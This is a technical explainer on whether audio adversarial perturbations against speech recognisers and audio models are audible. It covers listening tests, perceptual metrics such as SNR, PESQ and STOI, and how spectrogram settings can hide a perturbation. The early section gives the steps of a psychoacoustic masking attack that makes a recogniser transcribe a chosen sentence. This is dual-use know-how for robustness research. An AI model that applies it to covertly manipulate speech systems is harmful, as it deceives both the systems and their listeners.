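
### How masking hides a sound

A loud sound can make a quieter one inaudible if the two are close in frequency, an effect called masking. For example, a strong tone at 1,000 Hz masks a weak one at 990 Hz. MP3 compression uses masking to discard sounds that listeners wouldn't hear. Masking also affects sounds that come shortly before or after the loud one. In the model that Schwarzer and colleagues use, a loud sound masks quieter ones at the same frequency for up to 20 milliseconds before it and up to 100 milliseconds after it.

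An attacker can use masking to decide where to put a perturbation. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues did this to make a speech recogniser transcribe a sentence of their choice.

1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds, and measure the energy at each frequency.
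2. Find the maskers. These are peaks in the spectrum that people could hear in silence and that are stronger than anything close to them in frequency.
3. Estimate how strongly each masker covers the frequencies around it. Combine these estimates with the threshold in quiet, the level below which people hear nothing even in silence. The result is a masking threshold for every frequency in every window.
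4. Find a perturbation that produces the chosen sentence, using BIM with a limit that shrinks as the attack proceeds.
5. Remove the limit and minimise the recogniser's loss on the chosen sentence plus α times a masking penalty. The penalty is the average number of decibels by which the perturbation exceeds the threshold, counting frequencies below it as zero.

In the last stage, α is a weight, not a step size. The program raises α while the attack works, which forces more of the perturbation under the threshold, and lowers α when the attack stops working.

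Ordinary FGSM, BIM and PGD have no such penalty, so any of their noise that falls under the speech does so by luck.

Masking thresholds are estimates, and a perturbation below them can still be audible. Listeners in earlier studies had noticed such attacks, so Schwarzer and colleagues lowered all their thresholds by 12 dB for most experiments and by 16 dB for the listening test. They heard crackling when they lowered the thresholds by only 8 dB.

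Frequency also affects whether people hear sounds that nothing masks. In *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added several kinds of noise with the same RMS to recordings and asked 112 student volunteers to rate how audible each one was, from 1 (completely imperceptible) to 7 (highly noticeable). Clean audio averaged 1.17 and noise between 5 and 20 Hz averaged 1.33, while a Carlini-Wagner attack averaged 3.75. Human hearing usually starts at about 20 Hz. Many small loudspeakers also reproduce such low frequencies poorly, so some listeners may have received very little of the noise.

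### Three questions about the same sounds

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online to compare their masked attack with an earlier one by Carlini and Wagner that spreads its noise through the whole recording. Each person answered one of three questions on 20 clips or pairs of clips. They could replay the sounds and were instructed to wear headphones.

| Question | Carlini-Wagner | Masked attack | Comparison |
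|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any noise? | 66% yes | 23% yes | Clean clips: 19% yes |
| Which of these two is the original? | 82% correct | 66% correct | Guessing: 50% correct |
| Are these two clips identical? | 24% yes | 76% yes | Identical clips: 85% yes |

Each question has its own rate of false answers, so the percentages must be corrected before they can be compared. People reported noise in 19% of the clean clips and a difference in 15% of the identical pairs. If we assume, as in the ABX calculation, that listeners either hear the attack or answer as they would without it, they heard the Carlini-Wagner attack in about 58%, 64% and 72% of trials, in the order of the table. For the masked attack, the figures are 5%, 32% and 11%.

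So the same masked sounds seem nearly inaudible in answers to the first question and clearly audible to some people in answers to the second. A listener who hears a single clip has no original to compare it with and may take a faint hiss for part of the recording. A listener asked whether two clips are identical can still say yes despite slightly suspecting a difference. Asking which clip is the original forces a choice, so even a weak impression affects the result.

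Qin and colleagues consider the first question the most representative of a real attack because a victim would normally hear only the altered recording, so it is the right test of whether an attack would attract attention. Showing that people can't distinguish an attacked recording from the original requires a side-by-side test, and the 66% result is above chance.

Listeners' answers also depend on the other sounds in the test. In a second experiment, Qin and colleagues used louder attacks designed to survive echoes in a room. Listeners reported noise in 6% of clean clips, a third of the rate in the first experiment, probably because the obvious attacks changed their idea of what counts as noisy. Listeners also learn during a test. In the first experiment, they were about 3% better at detecting attacks in the second half.

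Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, asked 25 colleagues and friends similar questions. Their standard attack, a Carlini-Wagner type that keeps the L2 norm small, had an average SNR of 22.7 dB. The masked version had an SNR of only 7.1 dB, so its perturbation was about six times as large in amplitude.

| | Original | Carlini-Wagner type | Masked attack |
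|---|---|---|---|
| Called clean | 82% | 14% | 36% |
| Called identical to the original | 90% | 0% | 44% |
| Listener correctly picked the original | – | 80% | 80% |

The masked attack did better on the first two questions, even though it changed the signal much more, but it had no advantage on the third. Each percentage comes from only two recordings and about 50 answers. Even if the answers are independent, the 95% interval around 80% runs from roughly 66% to 90%, so a moderate difference between the attacks could easily have gone unnoticed.

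Their listeners also transcribed every clip correctly, including those with the attacks that they most often called unclean.

### Playback level

The measures computed from a file don't account for the volume at which someone plays it. Acousticians measure loudness in a room in decibels of sound pressure level, where 0 dB is roughly the quietest tone a young person with good hearing can detect. Conversation reaches a listener at about 60 to 65 dB.

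If someone plays the invented recording at 65 dB, FGSM with a limit of 0.002 and an SNR of 28 dB adds a perturbation at 65 − 28 = 37 dB. Vadillo and Santana mention that a person talking is about 30 dB louder than the background in a quiet room, which puts the background at about 35 dB, slightly quieter than the perturbation. Speech may mask the perturbation, but a listener will probably hear it in a pause, especially if it is a hiss and the room's noise is mostly a low rumble. Closed headphones make it easier to hear by blocking out the room's noise.

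The level of the perturbation rises with the volume control, although the SNR doesn't change:

| Playback level of the speech | FGSM noise at a limit of 0.002 | FGSM noise at a limit of 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|
| 55 dB | 27 dB | 7 dB |
| 65 dB | 37 dB | 17 dB |
| 75 dB | 47 dB | 27 dB |

At the smaller limit, the background sound in a quiet room would probably mask the noise if the recording were played at 55 or 65 dB. At 75 dB, someone wearing closed headphones might hear it in the pauses.

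Perturbations are harder to hide in quiet recordings because people turn up the volume. If the speech is so quiet that FGSM's SNR is only 8 dB, a listener who raises the speech to 65 dB also raises the perturbation to 57 dB, almost the level of conversation. This may have contributed to the near-perfect scores on quiet recordings in Vadillo and Santana's test, since they do not describe a fixed playback volume.

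Masking attacks also depend on playback volume, because the threshold in quiet is a sound pressure level. Qin and colleagues assume that the strongest frequency in the recording plays at 96 dB. Few people play speech that loud, so at normal volumes this part of their estimate tends to make the attack quieter than necessary.

### What informal listening leaves open

Researchers often judge whether a change is audible by listening to it themselves, as in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox notebook. Even Vadillo and Santana left perturbations made for individual recordings out of their experiment, because initial trials convinced them that these were "undoubtedly imperceptible". They may be right, but readers can't tell how far such a judgement applies to other listeners or recordings.

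Volume and equipment are the most obvious unknowns. In Ettenhofer and colleagues' survey, 64% of participants used headphones and the rest loudspeakers, which probably added to the variation between people.

The player may also change the sound. Some players bring every track to a similar loudness, and one that amplifies speech with an RMS of 0.005 to 0.05 also amplifies a perturbation of 0.002 to 0.02. Streaming services usually compress audio, which can remove quiet sounds near loud ones, where a masking attack puts its noise. Ettenhofer and colleagues used clips embedded from SoundCloud, a streaming service. The player showed a small picture of each waveform, which could have given listeners a visual clue.

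Expectation can bias the judgement either way. An author knows which file was attacked and may listen for a difference until one seems to appear, as it did for Qin and colleagues' listeners in 15% of identical pairs. An author who hopes the attack is inaudible may instead dismiss a faint noise as unimportant. A blind test, in which the listener doesn't know which clip is which, prevents both errors.

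Finally, an author who checks only a few clips can easily miss an audible attack. If an attack is audible in one recording out of ten, someone who tries five recordings chosen at random has a 59% chance of hearing nothing wrong. In Vadillo and Santana's experiment, listeners noticed one attack almost every time in quiet commands, but an author who tried only loud commands could have concluded that it was inaudible.

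### A listening test for FGSM, BIM and PGD

The published tests suggest a design that could settle how audible the three attacks are on raw audio.

1. **Choose varied recordings.** Use at least 40, with a range of loudness and some clear pauses. Keep them to about five seconds, because Schwarzer and colleagues' pilot listeners found ten-second clips too long to compare reliably.
2. **Make two sets of attacks.** In the first, give FGSM, BIM and PGD the same limit on each sample. In the second, give them the same SNR. Add white noise at that SNR as a control. Save everything as 16-bit files, then check that the attacked files still fool the model and measure the perturbations that remain.
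3. **Fix the playback.** Use one model of closed headphones in a quiet room and set the speech to a measured level, such as 65 dB. Apply the same volume setting to the original and the attacked version. Turn off automatic loudness adjustment and hide any picture of the waveform.
4. **Run an ABX test.** Start with a few strong attacks so that listeners learn what to listen for. Then randomise the order, allow replays and include occasional pairs with an obvious difference. Decide beforehand how many of these a person may miss before their answers are excluded.
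5. **Collect enough answers.** To support a claim that people hear an attack in fewer than 10% of trials, the whole 95% interval must lie below 55% correct. That takes about 385 answers if exactly half are right. Scores vary by chance, so a four-in-five chance of success requires nearly 800 independent answers for each attack even if nobody hears anything. Forty listeners with 20 trials each would provide that many answers, but more will be necessary if scores differ much between people or recordings.
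6. **Analyse listeners and recordings together.** A two-way bootstrap accounts for differences in both. Report the interval as well as the average, and give separate results for quiet, medium and loud recordings.
7. **Ask other people about single clips.** Play them a mixture of clean, attacked and white-noise clips and ask whether each contains noise. Listeners from the ABX test would already know what the attacks sound like.
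8. **Compare the attacks directly.** Play the original, then its FGSM and BIM versions at equal SNR in random order, and ask which sounds closer to the original. Repeat this for the other pairs of attacks. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) used this kind of forced choice with 200 volunteers to compare attacks on music. If listeners consistently prefer one method at equal SNR, its pattern of changes is less noticeable for reasons other than its strength.

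## How well numerical measures predict what listeners hear

Listening tests are slow and expensive, so most papers on audio attacks report measures computed from the files, such as SNR or PESQ. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* compared ten such measures with the judgements of 200 volunteers, and even the best measure matched those judgements only moderately well.

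### Six kinds of change to music

The study altered ten-second clips from 1,000 music tracks to make 18,000 pairs, each with an original and an altered clip. At least five volunteers rated each pair from 1 (identical) to 5 (dissimilar). In a second task, volunteers heard an original and two altered versions and chose the version that sounded closer to the original. Each version's score was the number of times volunteers chose it.

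The paper calls all six kinds of change adversarial, but it used no model's gradients to compute them:

- Gaussian noise with a limit on its L2 norm
- uniform random noise with a limit on each sample, between 0.1% and 1% of the clip's loudest sample
- noise in a single frequency band
- a pitch shift of up to five semitones
- a change in speed of up to 20%
- dynamic range compression, which makes loud passages quieter

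The uniform noise is the closest to the changes FGSM, BIM and PGD make. It is the same kind of noise as PGD's random start. On the invented recording, whose loudest sample is 0.3, its limits would range from 0.0003 to 0.003, giving SNRs from 49 down to 29 dB.

The strength of the Gaussian noise is less clear. The paper caps its L2 norm at 0.01 to 1 times the RMS of the music. Taken literally, this means an SNR of at least 52 dB for a clip of 160,000 samples. If the cap applies to the noise's RMS instead, the SNR could be as low as 0 dB.

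The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the altered clips matched the ranking from listeners' forced choices. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Measure | Type | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| NOMAD | Neural network for speech | 0.21 |
| CDPAM | Neural network for speech | 0.22 |
| SNR | Signal strength | 0.26 |
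| SESQA | Neural network for speech | 0.27 |
| PEMO-Q | Model of hearing | 0.31 |
| Log-spectral distance | Difference between spectra | 0.32 |
| Fréchet audio distance, VGGish | Neural network for general audio | 0.33 |
| Fréchet audio distance, two PANNS networks | Neural networks for general audio | 0.37 and 0.38 |
| Fréchet audio distance, MERT | Neural network for music | 0.44 |
| The study's trained model | MERT with additional training | 0.65 |

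Agreement with the five-point ratings was weaker still, from 0.18 for SNR to 0.35 for the best existing measure.

The trained model raised the best correlation from 0.44 to 0.65. About half of that gain came from training on these kinds of change, since a simpler addition to MERT trained on the same examples reached 0.55. The model was tested on new clips but with the same six kinds of change it was trained on, so it could score lower on gradient-based attacks.

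The test was especially difficult for SNR because a pitch-shifted waveform no longer lines up with the original. If the two are equally strong and uncorrelated, their difference has twice the energy of the original, so the SNR is −3 dB whether the pitch moved by one semitone or five. The forced choices also appear to compare only one version of each kind of change, so they don't test whether SNR can rank a louder and a quieter version of the same noise.

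### Noise, traffic and altered voices

In *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples*, Duan, Qu and colleagues (2023) tested several measures separately on three kinds of altered speech. They made 90 clips, 30 each with Gaussian noise, environmental sounds such as wind or traffic, and changes to pitch or rhythm. None of the clips came from an adversarial attack, though the Gaussian noise is the closest to what FGSM, BIM and PGD add. Thirty students rated, from 1 to 7, how similar each clip was to its original.

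Besides the L2 norm and the largest change to any sample, the team tested four measures:

- The signal-to-carrier ratio is SNR with the added sound counted as the noise.
- The harmonics-to-noise ratio compares the regular vibration of a voice with the irregular sound around it.
- NISQA is a neural network that predicts speech quality.
- The speech-regression score predicts ratings from features of the audio.

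These are the rank correlations with the students' ratings. The first two measures rise as a change gets larger, so −1 would be a perfect correlation for them.

| Measure | Noise | Environmental sounds | Pitch or rhythm | All 90 clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | −0.93 | −0.28 | −0.10 | −0.37 |
| Largest change to any sample | −0.92 | −0.48 | −0.01 | −0.46 |
| Signal-to-carrier ratio | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
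| Harmonics-to-noise ratio | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| NISQA | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Speech-regression score | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

With 30 clips in a group, a correlation between about −0.36 and 0.36 could easily be due to chance. For changes to pitch or rhythm, only the speech-regression score had a correlation outside that range. The L2 norm's correlation for environmental sounds also fell within it. The two simplest measures did best on noise.

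NISQA's correlation with human ratings was 0.84 for noise and 0.73 for environmental sounds, but only 0.14 for all the clips together. The same NISQA score can evidently correspond to different human ratings depending on the kind of change, so a measure that predicts ratings well within each group can fail when a study mixes them.

The signal-to-carrier ratio's 0.40 for noise is odd because, for these clips, the ratio is the ordinary SNR, which differs from the L2 norm only through the strength of the speech and the length of the clip. If the speech varied a lot in volume, the students may have reacted to how loud the noise was, regardless of how loud the speech was.

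Duan and colleagues explain the rating scale in terms of whether the speakers sound alike. The ratings are therefore limited evidence of audibility, because a voice can sound the same through obvious hiss. They also trained the speech-regression score on their own speech samples. If these included the rated clips, the score's correlations with the ratings overstate how well it would predict ratings of new clips.

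### Differences that people can only just hear

An attacker who wants to go unnoticed aims for changes near the limit of hearing, where standard measures can be poor predictors of what listeners hear. In *A Differentiable Perceptual Audio Metric Learned from Just Noticeable Differences*, Manocha, Finkelstein and colleagues (2020) asked listeners whether two recordings were exactly the same and collected about 55,000 answers. They adjusted the strength of the change after each answer to stay near the point where that listener could just hear it, then trained a network on the answers.

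They also checked how often various measures matched listeners' forced choices between versions. For speech altered by noise, echoes, compression and similar effects, PESQ matched 86% of the choices. For subtle high-frequency differences, it matched only 38%, which is worse than chance. Mean squared error, the square of the perturbation's RMS, matched 43% and 49% respectively, and the new network matched 72% and 88%.

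Learned measures predict listeners' ratings less well for sounds unlike their training data. CDPAM (Manocha, Jin and colleagues, 2021), the successor to DPAM, was trained on a wider range of differences. Its rank correlations with listeners' ratings were between 0.61 and 0.93 on eight sets of speech recordings, but only 0.22 on the altered music.

PESQ did much better in a recent test on speech altered with gradients. Huang and Toda (2026), in *Attacking UTMOS*, tried to lower the quality score that UTMOS, a neural network, gives a recording while keeping the recording close to the original. Their attack penalises the size of the change, as Carlini-Wagner does, and sets no limit on the change to each sample. Fourteen people rated 80 clips, including originals, clips with random noise, and attacks on the waveform and on two other representations of the audio. PESQ's linear correlation with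 their ratings was 0.90 across clips and 0.96 across the eight conditions.

However, most of the damage was easy to hear. The originals averaged 4.46 out of 5, and no altered condition averaged above 3.61. The result supports using PESQ to grade audible damage, but it can't show whether PESQ detects when damage becomes audible.

UTMOS was unreliable on these clips. Its average score was 2.51 for the random noise and 1.36 for one of the attacks, but listeners rated the attack higher, at 3.11 against 2.01 for the noise. A researcher who uses a learned quality score to guide an attack therefore needs to check the result with a different measure or with listeners.

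### 27 dB, 0.97 and 3.0 for the same audio

*TransferBreaker* provides three figures for one set of attacked speech, and they give quite different impressions. The attack, which the paper calls PGD, starts from the original recording, so it is a form of BIM. It adds momentum, meaning that each step partly continues in the direction of earlier ones. The limit for each recording depends on its RMS:

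ε = RMS · 10^(−27/20) ≈ 0.045 · RMS

For the invented recording, this is 0.0022, slightly above the limit of 0.002 in the earlier examples, and the SNR can't fall below 27 dB.

The attacked recordings, about four hours of Polish speech, had a PESQ of 3.0, which the paper calls fair to good, and a STOI of 0.97 out of 1, which it calls near-perfect intelligibility. The perturbation's energy hardly varied over time, so it would sound like a steady hiss. The paper sets its SNR limit to make the changes "nearly imperceptible", but acknowledges that the hiss may be faintly audible in pauses.

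STOI stands for short-time objective intelligibility. Taal, Hendriks and colleagues (2011), in *An Algorithm for Intelligibility Prediction of Time–Frequency Weighted Noisy Speech*, designed it to predict how well people understand speech. It works as follows:

1. Convert the clean and altered recordings to 10,000 samples per second and cut them into overlapping frames of about 26 milliseconds.
2. Discard every frame in which the clean speech is more than 40 dB below its loudest frame.
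3. Measure the strength of the sound in 15 frequency bands, centred between 150 and about 4,300 Hz.
4. In each band, take the rise and fall in strength over 384 milliseconds. Scale the altered version to match the clean one overall, and cap the effect of very large errors.
5. Compute the correlation between the two versions, then average over all bands and times.

Step 2 can remove hiss in the pauses from this calculation. In the earlier example of a clip that is half speech and half pause, the pause is 37 dB below the average level of the speech. The loudest frame is almost certainly at least 3 dB above that average, so step 2 would remove the whole pause. FGSM's perturbation was twice as strong as the recording in that half of the clip.

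In the remaining frames, noise 27 dB weaker than the speech barely changes how the speech rises and falls in strength, so the correlation stays near 1. Lowering the sampling rate removes any hiss above 5,000 Hz. People can understand speech perfectly well with hiss in the gaps, so STOI's insensitivity to this noise isn't a fault. Taal and colleagues distinguish intelligibility from quality and wanted noise in the gaps to have little effect on the score. STOI should rise as intelligibility rises, but it isn't a percentage, so a score of 0.97 doesn't mean that people understand 97% of the words.

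PESQ and SNR don't correspond well across papers either. FGSM had a PESQ of 2.23 at 28.5 dB in the ten-speaker experiment and 2.61 at 27.6 dB in Park and Kim's, compared with 3.0 for *TransferBreaker* at a minimum of 27 dB. Differences in the recordings, the attacks and the version of PESQ may all contribute.

### Why one number isn't enough

RMS and SNR weight all frequencies equally, but the ear is far more sensitive at around 3,000 Hz than at 100 Hz. If the 37 dB perturbation from the playback example were a 100 Hz hum, it would be only about 10 dB above the quietest tone people can hear at that frequency. A 3,000 Hz whistle of the same strength would have the same SNR of 28 dB, but it would be more than 40 dB above the quietest audible tone at 3,000 Hz.

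Whether people hear a perturbation also depends on the surrounding sound, which is why Ettenhofer and colleagues' masked attack could pass as clean more often than a much weaker one. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) had 20 people rate speech with adversarial perturbations and speech with white noise of the same strength. They rated the adversarial versions higher, especially at high noise levels. Masking may be the reason, or the attacks may have put less energy where hearing is most sensitive. SNR can't predict this difference in ratings because it was the same for both versions.

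Pauses are a problem for any average over time, as the half-silent clip showed. A measure could avoid this by giving a separate figure for each moment and frequency, but combining those figures into one score means deciding how much weight to give a brief, obvious noise relative to a faint, constant one. The right weighting depends on whether the score is meant to reflect comprehension, sound quality or detection.

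### When SNR is good enough

Researchers comparing versions of one attack on one recording may not need a full model of hearing. Korhonen and You (2012) made a similar case for images and video in *Peak signal-to-noise ratio revisited*. They found that the poor record of peak signal-to-noise ratio, a close relative of SNR, is often due to content, since the same value can correspond to different perceived quality in different pictures. When the content and type of distortion are fixed, it can perform about as well as more complex measures, or better.

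SNR works particularly well for ranking FGSM versions of one recording by how easy the perturbation is to hear, and so does the perturbation limit itself. Raising the limit from 0.001 to 0.002 doubles the perturbation without changing its pattern, apart from rounding and clipping at full scale. At the same playback volume, the doubled perturbation should be at least as easy to hear.

With BIM and PGD, changing the limit or the number of steps can also change the pattern. A 10 dB gap between two versions will usually outweigh any change in pattern, but a 1 dB gap may not. The 1.3 dB gap between FGSM and BIM in the worked example is too small to predict which would sound better.

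Even a correct ranking doesn't show which versions of a recording are inaudible. That requires finding the level at which listeners stop hearing the attack, which may differ between recordings, as it did for Vadillo and Santana's quiet and loud clips.

Averaging SNR over many recordings can also make the more noticeable attack look like the less noticeable one. If one attack has SNRs of 45 and 15 dB on two recordings and another has 28 dB on both, the first has the higher average, 30 dB. But it is probably easier to notice, because at 15 dB the noise has more than a sixth of the speech's amplitude.

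## When a perturbation shows on a log-frequency spectrogram

SNR and PESQ each reduce a recording to one number. A spectrogram plots time horizontally, frequency vertically and strength as colour, so a reader can look for the perturbation in the pauses or at high frequencies. Papers on audio attacks often print the original and attacked spectrograms side by side to suggest that the change is hard to notice, but the same perturbation can be visible or invisible depending on the plot's settings.

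### From samples to colours

librosa is a widely used Python library for analysing audio. With its standard settings and audio at 16,000 samples per second, it builds a log-frequency spectrogram like this:

1. Cut the recording into overlapping frames of 2,048 samples (128 milliseconds), starting a new frame every 512 samples (32 milliseconds).
2. Multiply each frame by a Hann window, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Without it, the abrupt ends of the frame would smear each tone over many frequencies.
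3. Apply a Fourier transform, which expresses the frame as a sum of waves at 1,025 frequencies, 7.8 Hz apart, from 0 to 8,000 Hz. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position in its cycle.
4. Keep the magnitudes and discard the phases.
5. Convert each magnitude to decibels relative to the largest one in the picture, so the strongest cell is at 0 dB and all others are negative.
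6. Raise everything below −80 dB to −80 dB. This is the display floor.
7. Turn the decibels into colours, from black at the floor through purple and orange to pale yellow at the peak.
8. Stretch the frequency axis so that every octave, or doubling of frequency, takes the same height.

One second of audio gives 32 columns and 1,025 rows, or about 33,000 cells.

The option for step 5 has a misleading name, "dBFS". The term normally means decibels relative to full scale, but in librosa zero is the level of the strongest cell in the picture, however quiet the recording. A separate option, "dB", measures relative to a magnitude of 1.

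The sampling rate also needs checking because librosa resamples audio to 22,050 samples per second on loading by default, which removes everything above 11,025 Hz. In a recording made at 44,100 samples per second, this removes half of a perturbation spread evenly over all frequencies.

### How far the noise lies below the peak

We can treat the perturbation as noise with a flat spectrum, meaning it is equally strong at all frequencies on average. Let σ be its RMS, A the amplitude of the strongest steady wave in the speech, and N the number of samples in a frame.

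The wave gives its cell a magnitude of A·N/4. One factor of a half comes from the window's average height, and the other from the Fourier transform, which splits a wave equally between a positive and a negative frequency. The picture shows only the positive one. The noise gives a typical cell a magnitude of σ·√(3N/8), because the squared window averages 3/8. The gap between them in decibels is therefore

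gap = 20 · log₁₀(A · √(N/6) / σ)

If the strongest wave in the invented recording has an amplitude of 0.1, its magnitude is 51.2. At a limit of 0.002, FGSM's perturbation has an RMS of 0.002 and a magnitude of 0.055, which is 59 dB below the peak. The next table shows the gap for other limits and frame lengths.

| FGSM limit | 512-sample frames | 2,048-sample frames | 4,096-sample frames |
|---|---|---|---|
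| 0.002 | 53 dB | 59 dB | 62 dB |
| 0.0005 | 65 dB | 71 dB | 74 dB |
| 0.0001 | 79 dB | 85 dB | 88 dB |

Longer frames make noise look weaker relative to a steady wave because the wave's magnitude grows in proportion to the frame length N, while the noise's grows only with the square root of N. Voices change pitch within a frame, so the difference will be smaller for real speech than in the table. librosa's documentation recommends 512-sample frames for speech and describes its default of 2,048 as suited to music. Plotting speech with the default therefore makes the perturbation look up to 6 dB weaker relative to the speech than it would with 512-sample frames.

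Long frames also hide short pauses. A 50-millisecond gap between two words is shorter than a 2,048-sample frame, so every frame that covers it also contains some speech. A 512-sample frame lasts 32 milliseconds and fits inside the gap.

The noise is 59 dB below the peak of the spectrogram, but the same attack has an SNR of only 28 dB. The gap is larger on the spectrogram because the noise's energy is spread over about a thousand rows, while a vowel's energy is concentrated in a few. The ear adds up noise over bands much wider than 7.8 Hz, so a hiss 59 dB below the spectrogram's peak can be plainly audible.

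### The display floor decides what appears

On an 80 dB scale, noise at −59 dB is 21 dB above the floor, about a quarter of the way up the colour range. In a silent pause or an empty frequency band, it appears as dark purple speckle where the original is black.

On a 60 dB scale, the same noise almost disappears. Its average level is less than 1 dB above the floor, and only about one in ten cells rises more than 4 dB above it, or 7% of the colour range. librosa's tutorial *Visualizing time-frequency content* changes the floor from 80 to 60 dB in one example "to suppress low-amplitude noise". That is sensible for a picture of a trumpet solo, but in a picture meant to reveal an attack, it hides most of the perturbation.

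At a limit of 0.0001, the noise averages 85 dB below the peak and is not visible even on an 80 dB scale. About 3% of cells rise above the floor by chance, half of them by less than 1 dB, which is too little to see against black. At a limit of 0.0005, the noise is 9 dB above the floor of an 80 dB scale, so it may be faintly visible in the pauses. It is well below the floor of a 60 dB scale.

Librosa sets the floor relative to the peak, so a loud sound elsewhere in the clip can also hide the perturbation. If someone whistles at an amplitude of 1 during the recording, the peak rises by 20 dB, which puts the noise 79 dB below it. The speckle disappears even though the speech and the attack are the same as before.

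Cropping has the opposite effect. A picture of the pause alone has a much lower peak, so the noise can fill it with bright colours. The documentation for a similar function, PyTorch's *torchaudio.functional.amplitude_to_DB*, warns that a clip split into snippets may give different values from the whole clip. This function has no floor by default, though the documentation calls 80 dB reasonable. Without a floor, plotting software usually stretches the colours down to the weakest cell, so the picture's range depends on the level of its quietest moment.

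Readers can't rank the three attacks by loudness from these spectrograms. In the worked example, BIM's perturbation was 1.3 dB quieter than FGSM's, which is less than 2% of an 80 dB colour range. Even PGD's random start, before any gradient steps, would look only 6% darker than the finished FGSM attack.

### Gradient signs need not be flat

A reasonable first assumption is that the perturbation looks like flat noise. *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (2022) shows an example in which the perturbation is spread evenly over time and frequency. But an FGSM perturbation is a sequence of +ε and −ε, so its spectrum depends on the order of the signs. Most of its energy is at low frequencies if neighbouring samples tend to have the same sign, and at high frequencies if the signs tend to alternate.

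A perturbation's pattern can affect its visibility more than the limit does. If the gradient's signs flip every 20 samples, the perturbation is a square wave that buzzes at 400 Hz. Its lowest component has an amplitude of 4/π times the limit, or 0.0025, which is 32 dB below the peak. This component would show as a bright horizontal line on either scale, even though the perturbation's RMS and SNR are the same as for flat noise at −59 dB.

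A perturbation confined to a tenth of the frequency range is a less extreme case. In that band, it would be 10 dB stronger than flat noise of equal RMS, so it would be visible on a 60 dB scale wherever the speech there is weak.

### Strong speech hides the change

In each spectrogram cell, the speech and the perturbation add as waves, so the level depends on how they line up and is not simply the sum of their decibels. *Measurement Uncertainty*, an interactive lesson on measuring signals in noise, uses an interfering wave with half the amplitude of the one being measured. The measured amplitude is 1.5 times the true one if the two waves are in phase, and half the true one if they are in opposite phase.

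The table shows this for cells where the speech is stronger or weaker than the perturbation, assuming the perturbation has its average strength of −59 dB in each cell.

| Speech in the cell | Opposite phase | A quarter cycle apart | Same phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| −39 dB, 20 dB above the noise | −0.9 dB | +0.04 dB | +0.8 dB |
| −49 dB, 10 dB above the noise | −3.3 dB | +0.4 dB | +2.4 dB |
| −59 dB, equal to the noise | falls to the floor | +3.0 dB | +6.0 dB |
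| −69 dB, 10 dB below the noise | +6.7 dB | +10.4 dB | +12.4 dB |
| −79 dB, 20 dB below the noise | +19.1 dB | +20.0 dB | +20.8 dB |

Where the speech is 20 dB stronger than the noise, the displayed level rises by at most 0.8 dB or falls by at most 0.9 dB. Either change is about 1% of an 80 dB colour range, or three steps on a map of 256 colours, and nobody comparing two printed pictures would notice it. At a limit of 0.002, this applies to every cell above −39 dB, roughly the brighter half of the colour scale. The vowels in the two pictures will therefore look identical even if the attack is audible in the pauses.

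Background noise in the original also makes the perturbation harder to see in pauses. If a pause contains flat noise with an RMS of 0.001, it already shows at −65 dB. FGSM at a limit of 0.002 raises the level to −58 dB, a change of 7 dB or 9% of the colour range. The pause becomes a lighter purple, which is harder to spot than purple replacing black. On a 60 dB scale, the pause changes from black to almost black.

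### What the logarithmic axis does to high frequencies

The range from 62.5 to 8,000 Hz covers seven octaves, and a logarithmic axis gives each one a seventh of the height. Flat noise has equal energy per hertz, so the top octave, from 4,000 to 8,000 Hz, contains about half of the noise energy in 14% of the picture.

Switching from a linear to a logarithmic frequency axis doesn't change the colour of each cell, but it shrinks the area where the perturbation is easiest to see. That area is the top octave, which is relatively empty because vowels have most of their energy at low frequencies. The top octave fills half the height of a linear spectrogram, but less of a logarithmic one.

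The mel scale lies between the two. It is roughly linear up to 1,000 Hz and logarithmic above. A post in the discussion thread *strange scaling of slaney mels* gives the formula that librosa appears to use:

m(f) = 3f/200 below 1,000 Hz

m(f) = 15 + 27 · log₆.₄(f/1,000) from 1,000 Hz up

This table compares the share of the picture's height that each frequency range gets.

| Frequencies | Share of flat noise | Linear axis | Mel scale | Logarithmic axis from 62.5 Hz |
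|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 Hz | 12.5% | 12.5% | 33% | 57% |
| 1,000 to 4,000 Hz | 37.5% | 37.5% | 45% | 29% |
| 4,000 to 8,000 Hz | 50% | 50% | 22% | 14% |

A log-frequency axis only changes the spacing of the 1,025 rows, while a mel spectrogram combines them into bands that get wider towards the top. With 80 bands up to 8,000 Hz, a band near the top covers nearly 40 rows. Adding up their energy makes flat noise about 16 dB stronger in that band than in a single row. Some software cancels this increase by dividing by the width of the band. The decibel figures for the log-frequency spectrogram therefore don't apply to a mel spectrogram of the same recording.

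A true logarithmic axis can't include 0 Hz, which would be infinitely far down. The log-frequency axis in librosa is linear below about 65 Hz and logarithmic above. The librosa source code gives the linear part the same height as one octave, so a spectrogram from 0 to 8,000 Hz is nearly eight octaves tall, and the top octave takes up about an eighth of the height.

Stretching the axis also changes the texture of the noise. The octave from 62.5 to 125 Hz has only eight rows, which appear as thick blocks, while the top octave has 512. If the picture is 700 pixels high, the top octave takes up fewer than 100 of them, so five or more rows share each line of pixels. Saving the picture at a low resolution can lose some of the speckle there.

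### What the picture can and can't show

A spectrogram makes it easy to see when an attack added energy and at which frequencies. If a model's output doesn't depend on the second half of a recording, BIM's perturbation stops halfway through, and on an 80 dB scale the speckle in the pauses would stop there too. A buzz appears as a line, a click as a vertical stripe, and a perturbation limited to high frequencies as a band along the top. At a limit of 0.02, flat noise is only 39 dB below the peak and fills every gap between words on either scale.

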